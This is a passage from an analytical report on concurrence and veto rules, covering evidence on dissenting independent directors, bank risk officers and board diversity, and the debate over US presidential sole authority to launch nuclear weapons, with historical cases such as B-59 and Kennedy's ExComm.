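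The same researchers got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the answers of several analysts. Together these two steps cut the average error by 61%. For questions that analysts can answer with a number, an organisation should probably collect independent estimates and average them before it pays for a challenge team. But averaging only removes errors that people make independently. It would have done little on the night of 7 October, when every intelligence official reportedly gave Halevi's office the same reassuring answer.

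## Giving outside directors power to oppose executives

The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit could warn senior officers but not stop them. A company's board of directors has more power, because it can refuse executives' proposals, demand information and dismiss the chief executive. The board holds these powers as a whole and usually decides by majority, so a single director who objects can be outvoted.

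Most boards include both executives and outside directors, and the outside directors are not employees of the company. An outside director counts as independent if they also have no close family or business ties to the people who run the company.

The power to demand information matters because insiders largely control what the board discusses. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) cites a 2004 survey of Chinese companies in which the chairman put 88% of proposals on the agenda and other insiders supplied the rest. If an outside director of the virus laboratory could not ask for the engineer's report on the filters, they would have to rely on the laboratory director's summary when voting. Dismissal is the most drastic power, but it may not last. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, and he returned within days.

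### Votes on the record

Few countries make companies publish how each director voted. Korea has done so since 2001 and China since 2004, which is why much of the evidence comes from those two countries. *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017), a preliminary paper, uses the votes of outside directors at the large companies in Korea's KOSPI 200 share index. Italy has no such rule, so *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) uses public disputes found by searching company filings and newspapers.

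| Study | Sample | How common dissent was | Contested proposals that passed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, China, 2004–2012 | 859 contested proposals | 0.6% of board meetings | 92% |
| Kim and Oh, Korea, 2001–2014 | 136,071 votes on 43,622 proposals | 0.81% of votes | 27% |
| Marchetti and colleagues, Italy, 2003–2016 | 54 open objections by independent directors, including 26 resignations | About 10% of listed companies over the whole period | Not reported |

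Open dissent was rare among both outside directors in Korea and voting members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, though the committee members were about eight times as likely to dissent.

To find out what makes a director object, Jiang and colleagues compared independent directors who voted differently on the same proposal. These directors faced the same company, managers and plan, so only differences between them could explain their votes. But the method uses only the 721 proposals on which the independent directors split, so it can't explain why most boards never split.

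On those proposals, independent directors had an average 34% chance of dissenting. The chance was about five percentage points lower for directors in their first term. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms, and managers strongly influence who gets a second, so a director in a second term has less to lose by annoying them. Directors were also less likely to dissent if they were older, or if they shared a home town, university, employer or military unit with the company's leaders. Lawyers dissented most, and people who ran other companies dissented least.

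A body that wants its outside members to speak up could give them a single long, non-renewable term. This would remove the possibility of reappointment, which first-term directors seem to worry about, though the Chinese study didn't test such terms.

### What happens to directors who object

Chinese directors who dissented were less likely to be reappointed than those who did not (44.6% against 55.6%) and more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7% against 7.1%). But over the next three years they gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other companies' boards than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented. The gain went mainly to directors who were not yet well known.

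Dissent also gave directors some protection from the regulator. When a company got into trouble for breaking the rules, 43.9% of its independent directors received a personal penalty. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting on the matter lowered a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. This estimate is less secure, because it mostly compares directors on different boards. Within a single board, the regulator tended to treat the independent directors alike once any of them had dissented, so a director who kept quiet could benefit from a colleague's objection.

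Other researchers have found that dissent is bad for a career. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna studied over 24,000 opinions by Chinese independent directors and, according to Marchetti and colleagues, found that dissenters often stopped serving on boards altogether. In the United States, Cassandra Marshall found that directors who resigned in open disagreement lost a net 85% of their board seats over five years. Resigning in public is a more serious break than voting no, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an organisation should not count on other employers to reward the people who oppose it.

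### What a lost vote can still achieve

Independent directors held only about a third of the seats on a typical Chinese board, which helps explain why 92% of the proposals they opposed still passed. Their objections still had an effect because companies had to disclose them. In the 21 days around the disclosure, the company's shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market. They fell by more, 3.0% to 3.5%, where few professional investors held the shares, so the news was more likely to come as a surprise.

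Lenders and regulators reacted too. Jiang and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones that had no dissent, before and after the dissent occurred. New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by 4.9% of assets in the following year. The chance of an official sanction rose by about 11 percentage points, from the usual 7%. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals its controlling shareholders had proposed. The regulator immediately opened an investigation, citing their votes, and penalised both the company and its chairman.

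Share prices probably fell because investors learned about a problem that already existed, not because dissent harmed these companies. The sanctions are harder to interpret, since some directors may have dissented because they expected an investigation. But a director who loses a vote can clearly still alert people outside the company.

Alerting outsiders after the vote may be too late if nobody can reverse the decision. A lender can refuse the next loan and a shareholder can sell, but neither can contain a virus that has already escaped. A board making such decisions would need to delay action after the vote long enough for someone outside to respond to the dissent.

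In Italy, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% over two days when independent directors voted against a decision, but rose by 2.7% when they resigned in protest. Investors may have expected a resignation to bring changes in management, or been glad that the director had gone. Each average covers only 19 cases, and Marchetti and colleagues warn that other company news may have affected the prices.

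A director who resigns cannot vote on later proposals. Italian law gives directors a reason to stay and object. Directors who promptly record their dissent from a decision in the minutes and notify the company's auditors are not liable for harm it causes, provided they were not negligent. Directors who resign without recording an objection do not get this protection.

### When directors can stop a proposal

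Korean directors had much more success, with companies rejecting, postponing or modifying 73% of the proposals that drew at least one dissenting vote. Outside directors held slightly more than half of the seats on the average board, so they could often block a proposal if they voted together. Companies also published the directors' votes only later, before the shareholders' meeting, so a dissenting vote was less useful as a public protest.

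In years when a company's board rejected, postponed or modified at least one proposal, its share price was 7.5% less volatile than otherwise expected. Dissent that may not have changed anything had no statistically significant relationship with volatility. This fits the idea that directors reduce risk by blocking, delaying or changing proposals, but it is only a correlation. A company that was already cautious might have both a stricter board and a steadier share price.

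Kim and Oh used absences to try to show that an earlier step in the argument is causal, that more variety on a board leads it to reject more proposals. When an outside director misses a meeting, those who attend are usually more alike, and if the absence is unrelated to the agenda, it works rather like an experiment. Less varied groups rejected fewer proposals. The assumption would fail if directors stayed away to avoid a quarrel, and the test did not measure whether rejections made companies safer.

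Rejecting proposals had no overall relationship with profits or with the market's valuation of the company. It appeared to help companies with many lines of business and to hurt valuations in industries where mergers were frequent, perhaps because delay does more harm there. But *Independent directors' dissensions and firm value* (Choi, Rabarison and Wang, 2021) found that dissent by Korean directors raised firm value, including in comparisons of closely matched companies. The results may differ partly because one study measured rejection and the other measured dissent. Both studies looked at financial outcomes, which are not close to a measure of catastrophe.

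More recent figures suggest that Korean directors rarely use their power. In June 2026 The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* counted 2,929 agenda items. Only eight were rejected or postponed because of opposition or withheld votes, and in most of those cases company insiders also opposed the item. When LG Electronics decided to take control of a robotics company, one outside director argued that the business case was weak, but the other six directors approved the deal.

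An outside director told the newspaper that companies often avoid submitting items that the board is likely to reject. The board may be strong enough that managers drop bad plans, or managers may be making the important decisions elsewhere.

There is some evidence that managers bring fewer doubtful proposals to directors who are free to object. Among directors voting on the same proposal at a Chinese company, those in their first term dissented less. That pattern disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different boards, which they attribute to managers holding back doubtful proposals from the freer directors. So a board that has never refused a proposal could be very strong or very weak. Someone judging it should ask what managers withdrew or changed before the vote, and whether any dangerous decisions never reached the board.

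### Chief risk officers

Outside directors work part-time. The Chinese boards in the 2004 survey met about seven times a year, and Korean boards about twelve. Outside directors depend on someone inside the company to notice danger between meetings and tell them. In banks this is usually the job of a chief risk officer, an executive who tracks the bank's total exposure to losses and tries to restrain the traders and managers who profit from taking risks.

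Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banks that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They gave each bank a yearly score based on how much importance it attached to its risk managers and how well its board oversaw risk. They compared these scores with each bank's tail risk, defined as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days).

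Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. An earlier version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* also reported that these banks had entered the crisis with fewer mortgage-backed securities and risky trading assets. This makes the result more believable, since a good risk officer should have questioned those investments.

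But cautious banks may simply hire strong risk officers and also take fewer risks. To account for lasting differences between banks, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010 and found that it had lower tail risk after years in which its score was higher. A bank might also become more cautious after a bad scare, cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer at the same time. They concluded from further statistical tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

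In the same study, banks that had high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did. The banks that most needed an internal opponent seem to have been less inclined than others to appoint one.

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment, because a bank's size, not its attitude to risk, determined whether it had to comply. They found that the requirements did not reduce risk.

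The two results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong and independent risk managers were, while the law required only that the posts exist. They had raised the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but give them no real power. They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which measured a risk manager's power by their share of the combined pay of the five highest-paid executives. It found that lenders with more powerful risk managers had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued. A risk committee could even lead a board to accept more risk, if it makes the other directors more confident that someone is monitoring risk.

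*Chronicles of risk management practices in EU banks* scored listed banks in 12 European countries from 2000 to 2016 and again found lower tail risk where risk management was stronger. It shares the original study's weakness, because these banks also chose their own arrangements. A powerful risk officer probably helps, but there is little reason to expect much from the title alone when an unwilling organisation grants it because the law requires it.

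### Directors who differ from one another

Companies can also choose directors with different backgrounds, which seems to increase dissent. Kim and Oh gave each Korean board one point for each of five characteristics (age, time on the board, industry experience, nationality and gender) on which its members varied more than the typical board's. Each extra point raised the chance of a dissenting vote by 0.76 percentage points, almost doubling the average rate. Directors with typical backgrounds also dissented more, so the effect did not come only from the unusual members.

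The evidence is mixed on whether diverse boards take fewer risks. Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker found in 2016 that companies whose directors differed more in characteristics such as age, gender and education had steadier share prices. In the same year, Giannetti and Zhao linked diversity in directors' ethnic origins to more volatility. Both results are plausible, because diverse directors may block a chief executive's riskier plans or bring in ideas that the company would not otherwise have tried.

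There is also evidence that differences among directors can be harmful. In *Do Opposites Attract?*, Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2012) studied American companies between 2001 and 2006. They measured the spread of directors' industry expertise as 1 − Σ*x*ᵢ², where *x*ᵢ is the share of the directors' other board seats that are in industry *i*. The spread is zero if all the other seats are in one industry, and 0.75 if they are divided equally among four.

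Companies with a wider spread had a lower market value relative to the book value of their assets. When the spread was one standard deviation wider, this ratio was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The pattern could also arise if struggling companies recruit more varied directors, but the results were similar for companies that had to recruit varied directors because of outside constraints, such as a shortage of qualified people nearby. Investors also reacted less favourably when companies with varied boards announced acquisitions.

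Knyazeva and colleagues blame the difficulty of coordinating people who see things differently, and some theoretical models predict that such boards will deadlock. They also report that directors with dissimilar shareholdings reduce firm value, but this result is doubtful because of how they measure dissimilarity. They apply the same formula to each director's share of the board's total holdings, and the result is highest when all directors own the same amount. The formula therefore measures how equal the directors' stakes are, which is almost the opposite of how much their incentives differ.

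Anderson and colleagues found in 2011 that variety in directors' demographics, education and board seats improved performance. The findings may conflict because people with different backgrounds can still judge the same technical question, whereas a board of specialists from unrelated industries may have only one member who understands it. For the virus laboratory, two safety engineers who disagree about filters would be more useful than an engineer and a retailer.

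Another limitation is that all of these studies measure value to shareholders. The more varied American boards invested less and paid out more in dividends. That caution may have hurt shareholders, but a company that makes fewer bold investments might also cause fewer disasters. The study can't distinguish good projects that the board wrongly refused from dangerous ones that it was right to stop.

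### Who chooses the directors

Independent directors are often selected with help from the people they are meant to oppose. A governance expert told The Asia Business Daily that, in Korean nomination committees, people close to the company's owner are almost always chosen in advance. A director who owes their seat to the chief executive can meet every formal test of independence and still be reluctant to vote no.

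Italy offers a partial remedy. Shareholders with a minimum stake, generally between 1% and 2%, can propose their own list of candidates, and investment funds often do so together. At least one director must come from the second-placed list, provided its backers have no connection with the winners. Directors from these minority lists made 42.5% of the objections Marchetti and colleagues found, but were only 5.4% of a comparison group of directors, most of whom had resigned without a dispute.

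This suggests that directors chosen by someone else are more willing to object, but it doesn't show that they are right more often. They may be defending the interests of whoever chose them. With one or two seats on a board of twelve, they can't block a decision alone.

Companies may resist even modest changes. From September 2026, large Korean companies had to let shareholders concentrate all their votes on one candidate if enough of them asked, which makes it easier for a minority to win a seat. Before the rule took effect, some companies reduced the number of directors or staggered their terms. Both changes leave fewer seats to fill at each election, so a minority needs more votes to win one. Anyone setting up an independent board should therefore protect the number of seats and the length of terms, as well as the method of appointment.

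### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Even a board that shareholders choose freely and that serves them perfectly may expose everyone else to too much risk. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can launch a product that will earn it $2 billion if all goes well. If the launch goes wrong, the company will collapse and the world will suffer $10 trillion of damage. These figures are invented, but the owners' position is realistic because shareholders normally can't lose more than they have invested.

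For the owners, a wrong approval costs $100 billion and a wrong refusal costs $2 billion, a ratio of 50 to 1, so they gain on average from launching the product if the chance of disaster is below about 2%. For the world as a whole, the ratio is 5,000 to 1, so the launch is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.02%. A board acting faithfully for its shareholders would therefore accept a risk 100 times higher than the public should.

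The gap also affects which voting rule looks sensible. If the three reviewers from the virus laboratory screened such decisions, and 5% of the decisions were dangerous, a cost ratio of 50 would justify majority rule. At a ratio of 5,000, the company should refuse even proposals that all three reviewers approved.

Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, argues that ordinary boards may be unable to restrain banks, partly because governments guarantee some of the banks' debts. Depositors and lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to object to risky behaviour. Bank shareholders lost heavily in 2008, so better risk management served both them and the public. But Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between strong risk management and share returns in calmer years, so an executive who wanted to please investors in 2005 had little reason to give the risk officer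 more power.

The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, because many shareholders own parts of hundreds of companies, and a worldwide disaster would damage those investments and harm the shareholders personally. But a fund manager who compares this year's returns with a rival's may give that risk little weight, and directors generally owe their legal duties to their own company and its shareholders.

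Even the most independent director can still be working for the owners, so more independence from executives would not ensure that directors protect the public. A company could give some directors an explicit duty to the public, or let an outside body appoint them and require their consent for the most dangerous decisions. A government could copy the Chinese disclosure rule and require companies to report any director's dissent on such a decision to a safety regulator before going ahead. The Chinese regulator could act because it already had rules against cheating investors. A safety regulator would need its own rules about what risks a company may impose on other people, and the power to stop the company during an investigation.

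## Requiring a second person's consent to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have used concurrence rules for decades, but mostly at the bottom of the chain of command. In the United States, two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, but the president alone decides whether to launch one. This power is known as sole authority.

### How an American launch order works

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, pieced together the procedure from public documents and interviews with former officials.

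| Step | What happens | Must a second person agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and duty officers judge whether it is an attack | Nobody is deciding to launch yet |
| Advice | The president joins an emergency conference with military and civilian advisers | No. The president can ignore them or leave them out |
| Decision | The president picks a strike from a prepared list or asks for a new one | No |
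| Identification | The president proves his identity with a code from a card | No. Officers check who is giving the order |
| Transmission | The Pentagon's command centre sends the forces an encrypted message of about 150 characters | No formal veto, though officers must refuse an illegal order |
| Launch from land | Both officers in a crew turn their keys at the same time | Yes, and a second crew must do the same |
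| Launch from a submarine | The captain and three other officers take part | Yes |

Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. A crew casts one vote to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. The six officers in the other three crews could therefore refuse without stopping the launch.

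Letting any two of five crews launch nuclear weapons is a compromise between two demands. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. As an invented example, suppose each crew has a 20% chance of being unable to carry out a real order, perhaps because an attack has killed it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning its keys without an order. With only two crews, both of which must act, a real order would fail 36% of the time, and the chance of an unauthorised launch would be one in a million. With any two of five crews, a real order would fail only 0.7% of the time, but an unauthorised launch would be about ten times as likely. The crews also need unlocking codes that arrive with the order, which makes an unauthorised launch much less likely.

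*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. The two-person rule divides the ability between two people so that a lone officer cannot start a war. It was never meant to guard against a bad decision by the president.

### Relying on officers to refuse

The officers between the president and the missiles must disobey an illegal launch order, but only a few senior ones would know enough to recognise it, so they are a weaker safeguard than some people believe. A crew in an underground bunker would not know why the president had given the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

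Even the senior officers might not refuse. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than say no. The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. When a Senate committee asked Kehler what would happen if the president ignored a military lawyer's advice that an order was illegal, he said it would be a "very interesting constitutional situation" (Singh 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*).

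Officials have twice improvised a check on the president. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, reportedly told military leaders to bring any nuclear order to him or Henry Kissinger first. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop a launch. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) criticised Congress for still not having changed the procedure more than a year after Milley's instruction.

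Wellerstein reasonably asks people who count on the military to refuse a nuclear launch order why they wouldn't make that veto formal. The rules can name whoever should have that power, and if nobody should, officers ought to know that before a crisis.

### Who decides in other nuclear states

Other countries might offer a model, but experts disagree about how their systems work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) presents several countries' systems as safer than the American one because they involve more people. In 2019, Wellerstein concluded that one leader appears to hold the authority to use nuclear weapons in practically every nuclear state.

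| Country | Union of Concerned Scientists | Wellerstein |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister gives the order, but defence officials could appeal to the monarch | The prime minister decides, and the military has no discretion |
| France | The president alone, though two military chiefs may be involved | The president, but a senior officer on his staff may hold half of the codes |
| Russia | The system is designed to stop one person from ordering a launch | Two of three officials must act, and the president may always have to be one of them |
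| China | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair alone | The heads of two committees, who are the same man |
| India | A council | The prime minister, as head of a council |
| Pakistan | A council, by consensus | The prime minister, as head of a council |
| Israel | Tight civilian control, not one person | Possibly the prime minister and defence minister together |

Much of the conflict comes from counting different things, and much of the rest comes from secrecy. Lewis and Tertrais found that parliamentary governments such as India's and Pakistan's expect ministers to decide together, even where the prime minister has the legal authority to decide alone. Someone who counts everyone who takes part will call that a group decision, even if none of the ministers could block the prime minister.

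Israel seems to have the clearest rule requiring a second person's consent, because another minister reportedly fills that role when the prime minister is also defence minister. Russia's rule may be real too, but the president appoints the other two officials. Britain's appeal to the monarch would work only if an official had the time and courage to make it. None of these accounts shows that shared authority has prevented a nuclear strike.

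### Speed

The usual argument for sole authority is that there may be no time to get a second person's consent. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half as long. After detection and briefing, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, by the former launch officer Bruce Blair, reports that in exercises and real alerts officials often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes no adviser joined the call.

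But the ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would survive, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets the president "ride out" an attack and respond later. If a second official vetoed retaliation during those ten minutes, the country could lose many of its land-based missiles but could still strike back.

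The time pressure also comes mostly from Russia. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argued in 2019, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that a nuclear crisis with China would probably grow out of a conventional war over days or months. They also thought North Korea's forces were unlikely to require a decision within minutes.

Haste is dangerous because American warning systems have produced several false alarms. A second decision-maker would offer limited protection against these, since both people would rely on the same sensors. Waiting for a different kind of evidence, such as radar tracks that confirm what satellites detected, is more useful. Even simple corrections can be slow. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to text them a correction, longer than a missile from Russia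 would take to arrive.

The argument that requiring consent would take too long mostly doesn't apply when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first. Feaver distinguishes between when the military wakes the president and when the president wakes the military. In the second case, no missiles are on their way, so the command centre has time to ask questions. The difficult case is when an enemy seems about to launch. A strike to prevent that would be first use, but the president might still have only minutes to decide, and might be wrong about the enemy's intentions.

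### Deterrence and civilian control

An enemy might be more willing to attack if it thought that a second official would hesitate, or that killing that official would prevent retaliation. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see states that make these decisions collectively as less credible. This is weak reassurance, because there are few such states and they keep their procedures secret, but it leaves those who claim the opposite with some burden of proof. Wellerstein suggests letting authority revert to the president alone in circumstances fixed in advance. If these included the second official's death, an enemy would gain little by killing that official.

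Threats to use nuclear weapons first are a harder case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Singh argues that a president who needed Congress's permission could not make such a threat credible. Baker's warning was a bluff, because the government had privately ruled out nuclear use, and analysts disagree about whether it worked. A public consent rule would make such bluffs harder, which is a disadvantage if they deter attacks.

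The argument from civilian control goes back to 1945. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which also allowed the air force to drop more bombs as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express authority. Later presidents also restrained their generals. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that most presidents were horrified by the war plans they inherited and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons.

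This history is a good reason to require a civilian's consent, but it doesn't justify letting one civilian decide alone. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that Cold War planners worried about the military and assumed that the leader would be sane. If generals are now supposed to stop a reckless president, they have the veto that civilian control was meant to deny them.

Fear of voters may not restrain a president either. Singh cites a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that described an imaginary war with Iran. Most of the Americans surveyed said they would support a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city if the alternative was losing many American troops.

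### Comparing the proposals for reform

The main proposals differ in whose consent the president would need. *The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) proposes that two officials certify the order. *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (Gronlund, 2025) recommends requiring consent from the next two people in the line of succession. *Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2021) recommends requiring it from the vice president and the defence secretary. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would require a vote of Congress.

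| Proposal | Who must agree | Applies to | If they cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary (the order is valid) and attorney general (it is legal) | Any use, except under enemy attack | Officials they have designated act for them |
| Gronlund | Normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House | Any use | The president can decide alone |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defence secretary | First use | The deputy defence secretary and secretary of state decide |
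| Markey and Lieu | Congress, in a declaration of war that expressly authorises a nuclear strike | First use | No first use |

Singh favours certification because it keeps the decision with the president and spares officers from judging whether an order is legal. Its weakness is that a legal strike can still be a terrible idea. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it would save 170 million Americans. The lawyers would want evidence for that prediction, but the evidence could be wrong. The president can also dismiss both certifiers.

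The president cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* adds that the emergency management agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession and can contact them at short notice. The president would choose the plan, and the other two would only approve or veto it.

Jonas and McWhorter object that a Speaker from the rival party might bargain over consent, and ask whether anyone can imagine Trump seeking the approval of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker. They have a point about bargaining, but a Speaker from the other party is also less likely to share the president's assumptions than the people their own plan relies on, the president's running mate and an official he appointed.

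Requiring a vote of Congress would have the most democratic legitimacy but would be the least practical option. Jonas and McWhorter doubt that Congress could keep the debate secret, and think that an enemy who heard of it would probably attack first. Singh worries about what would happen if one chamber approved a strike and the other refused. Wellerstein suspects that the bill's supporters expect Congress never to approve a strike, which would make the bill in effect a ban on first use. But members of Congress have sometimes been more warlike than the president. Blair also feared that a declaration of war might leave the president free to make a bad nuclear decision years later, though the bill partly addresses this by requiring express authorisation.

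All these plans face a constitutional objection, because the president is commander in chief and it is unclear how far anyone else may control the weapons he uses. A president could accept a consent rule by executive order, but a successor could cancel it. Lewis and Tertrais would instead require the president to consult senior officials when time allows, without giving them a veto. This requirement is easier to defend legally, but a president determined to strike could consult them and then do so anyway.

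Knight-Boyle rejects two-person control partly because an absent or stubborn official could leave the country unable to respond to an attack. This objection is much stronger against requiring consent for retaliation than against requiring it for first use. A sensible rule would require consent for first use from at least one civilian whom the president can't dismiss. As with the virus laboratory's emergency exception, the president should not be able to bypass the rule by unilaterally declaring that an attack is under way.

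More time to decide would probably help more than a veto when the decision is whether to retaliate. One proposal is to take land-based missiles off high alert. Weaver objects that their guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that two countries racing to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis might each be tempted to strike first. He may be right about the guidance systems, but the president can still choose to wait while the missiles stay on alert.

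Congress has not adopted any of these plans. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025, and in May Representative Scott Peters proposed that the defence secretary certify any first strike. Another bill would require only that the secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when war has not been declared. Dumbacher thought first-use reform was possible but unlikely in the current political climate, although 61% of Americans polled said they were uncomfortable with sole authority.

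The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has made the issue more urgent. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear decision. By November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*. These appeals show alarm but are not evidence that an attack is planned. The Pentagon has been "increasing" the president's nuclear options, according to testimony by the official Elbridge Colby that Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. The president would have more strikes to choose from and would still not need anyone's consent to order one.

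### The submarine B-59

No American president since 1945 has ordered a nuclear strike, so there is no direct test of a rule requiring a second person to consent to a president's order. The best-known story of a second person preventing nuclear use comes from a Soviet submarine. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew were exhausted, the air was stiflingly hot, and they had lost contact with Moscow.

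In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, but three officers had to agree and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team and whose account appeared in print about 40 years later. Orlov recalled that Savitsky thought war might have started and angrily ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, talked with Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote.

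Other witnesses disagreed. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close by. The captains also had different memories of their instructions about the nuclear torpedoes, so it is uncertain whether any rule required three officers to agree.

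Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky, the submarine's frightened captain, but the story is poor evidence that a formal veto prevented nuclear war. Arkhipov was well placed to influence Savitsky even without a veto, because he held the same rank and was chief of staff of the submarine brigade. He did not depend on the captain's goodwill as a junior officer would have. Requiring the consent of someone with that kind of standing is probably a better safeguard than requiring it from someone the first officer can punish.

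### Kennedy's advisory committee

During the same crisis, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, known as ExComm, could advise President Kennedy but not stop him. Some members split into groups that wrote rival plans, one for an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and one for a naval blockade, and then criticised each other's work. Kennedy stayed away from some early meetings, and his brother Robert later said that people spoke more freely as a result. Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, but he chose the blockade.

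Kennedy was sometimes more cautious than the committee. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he held back. Most of the committee also opposed removing American missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviets removing theirs from Cuba. That evening Kennedy met a smaller group and sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. He kept the promise secret from the rest of the committee.

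If Kennedy had needed the committee's consent for every major step, it might have blocked the concession that helped end the crisis. Needing its consent only to attack would have left him just as free to wait and bargain, which supports the earlier advice to require agreement only for the step that could cause irreversible harm.

But the committee might not have stopped a more aggressive president. Several members wanted to attack, and none of them knew that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. A member asked to consent to an attack would have lacked the same information as the president. The participants' memories are also unreliable. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the historian Sheldon Stern found from the tapes that Robert Kennedy had been more hawkish than his memoir suggests.

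### When extra safeguards backfire

So far the main drawback of requiring a second person's consent has been delay or a wrong refusal. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can also make the disaster it is meant to prevent more likely. He described several ways this can happen, though he was writing mainly about guards at nuclear facilities.

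An extra guard may be a traitor. If each of ten guards has a 1% chance of helping thieves, and one traitor is enough for the theft to succeed, the chance that at least one is a traitor is 9.6%. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her. This danger is much smaller when the added person can only withhold consent, since a disloyal vice president with a veto could block a strike but not start one. The danger would grow if a reform gave more people the power to order a launch.

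People may also take less care because they rely on one another. If two careful reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and err independently, requiring both to approve lets 4% through. If each relies on the other so much that each misses 45%, and their errors are still independent, slightly more than 20% get through, which is worse than having one careful reviewer.

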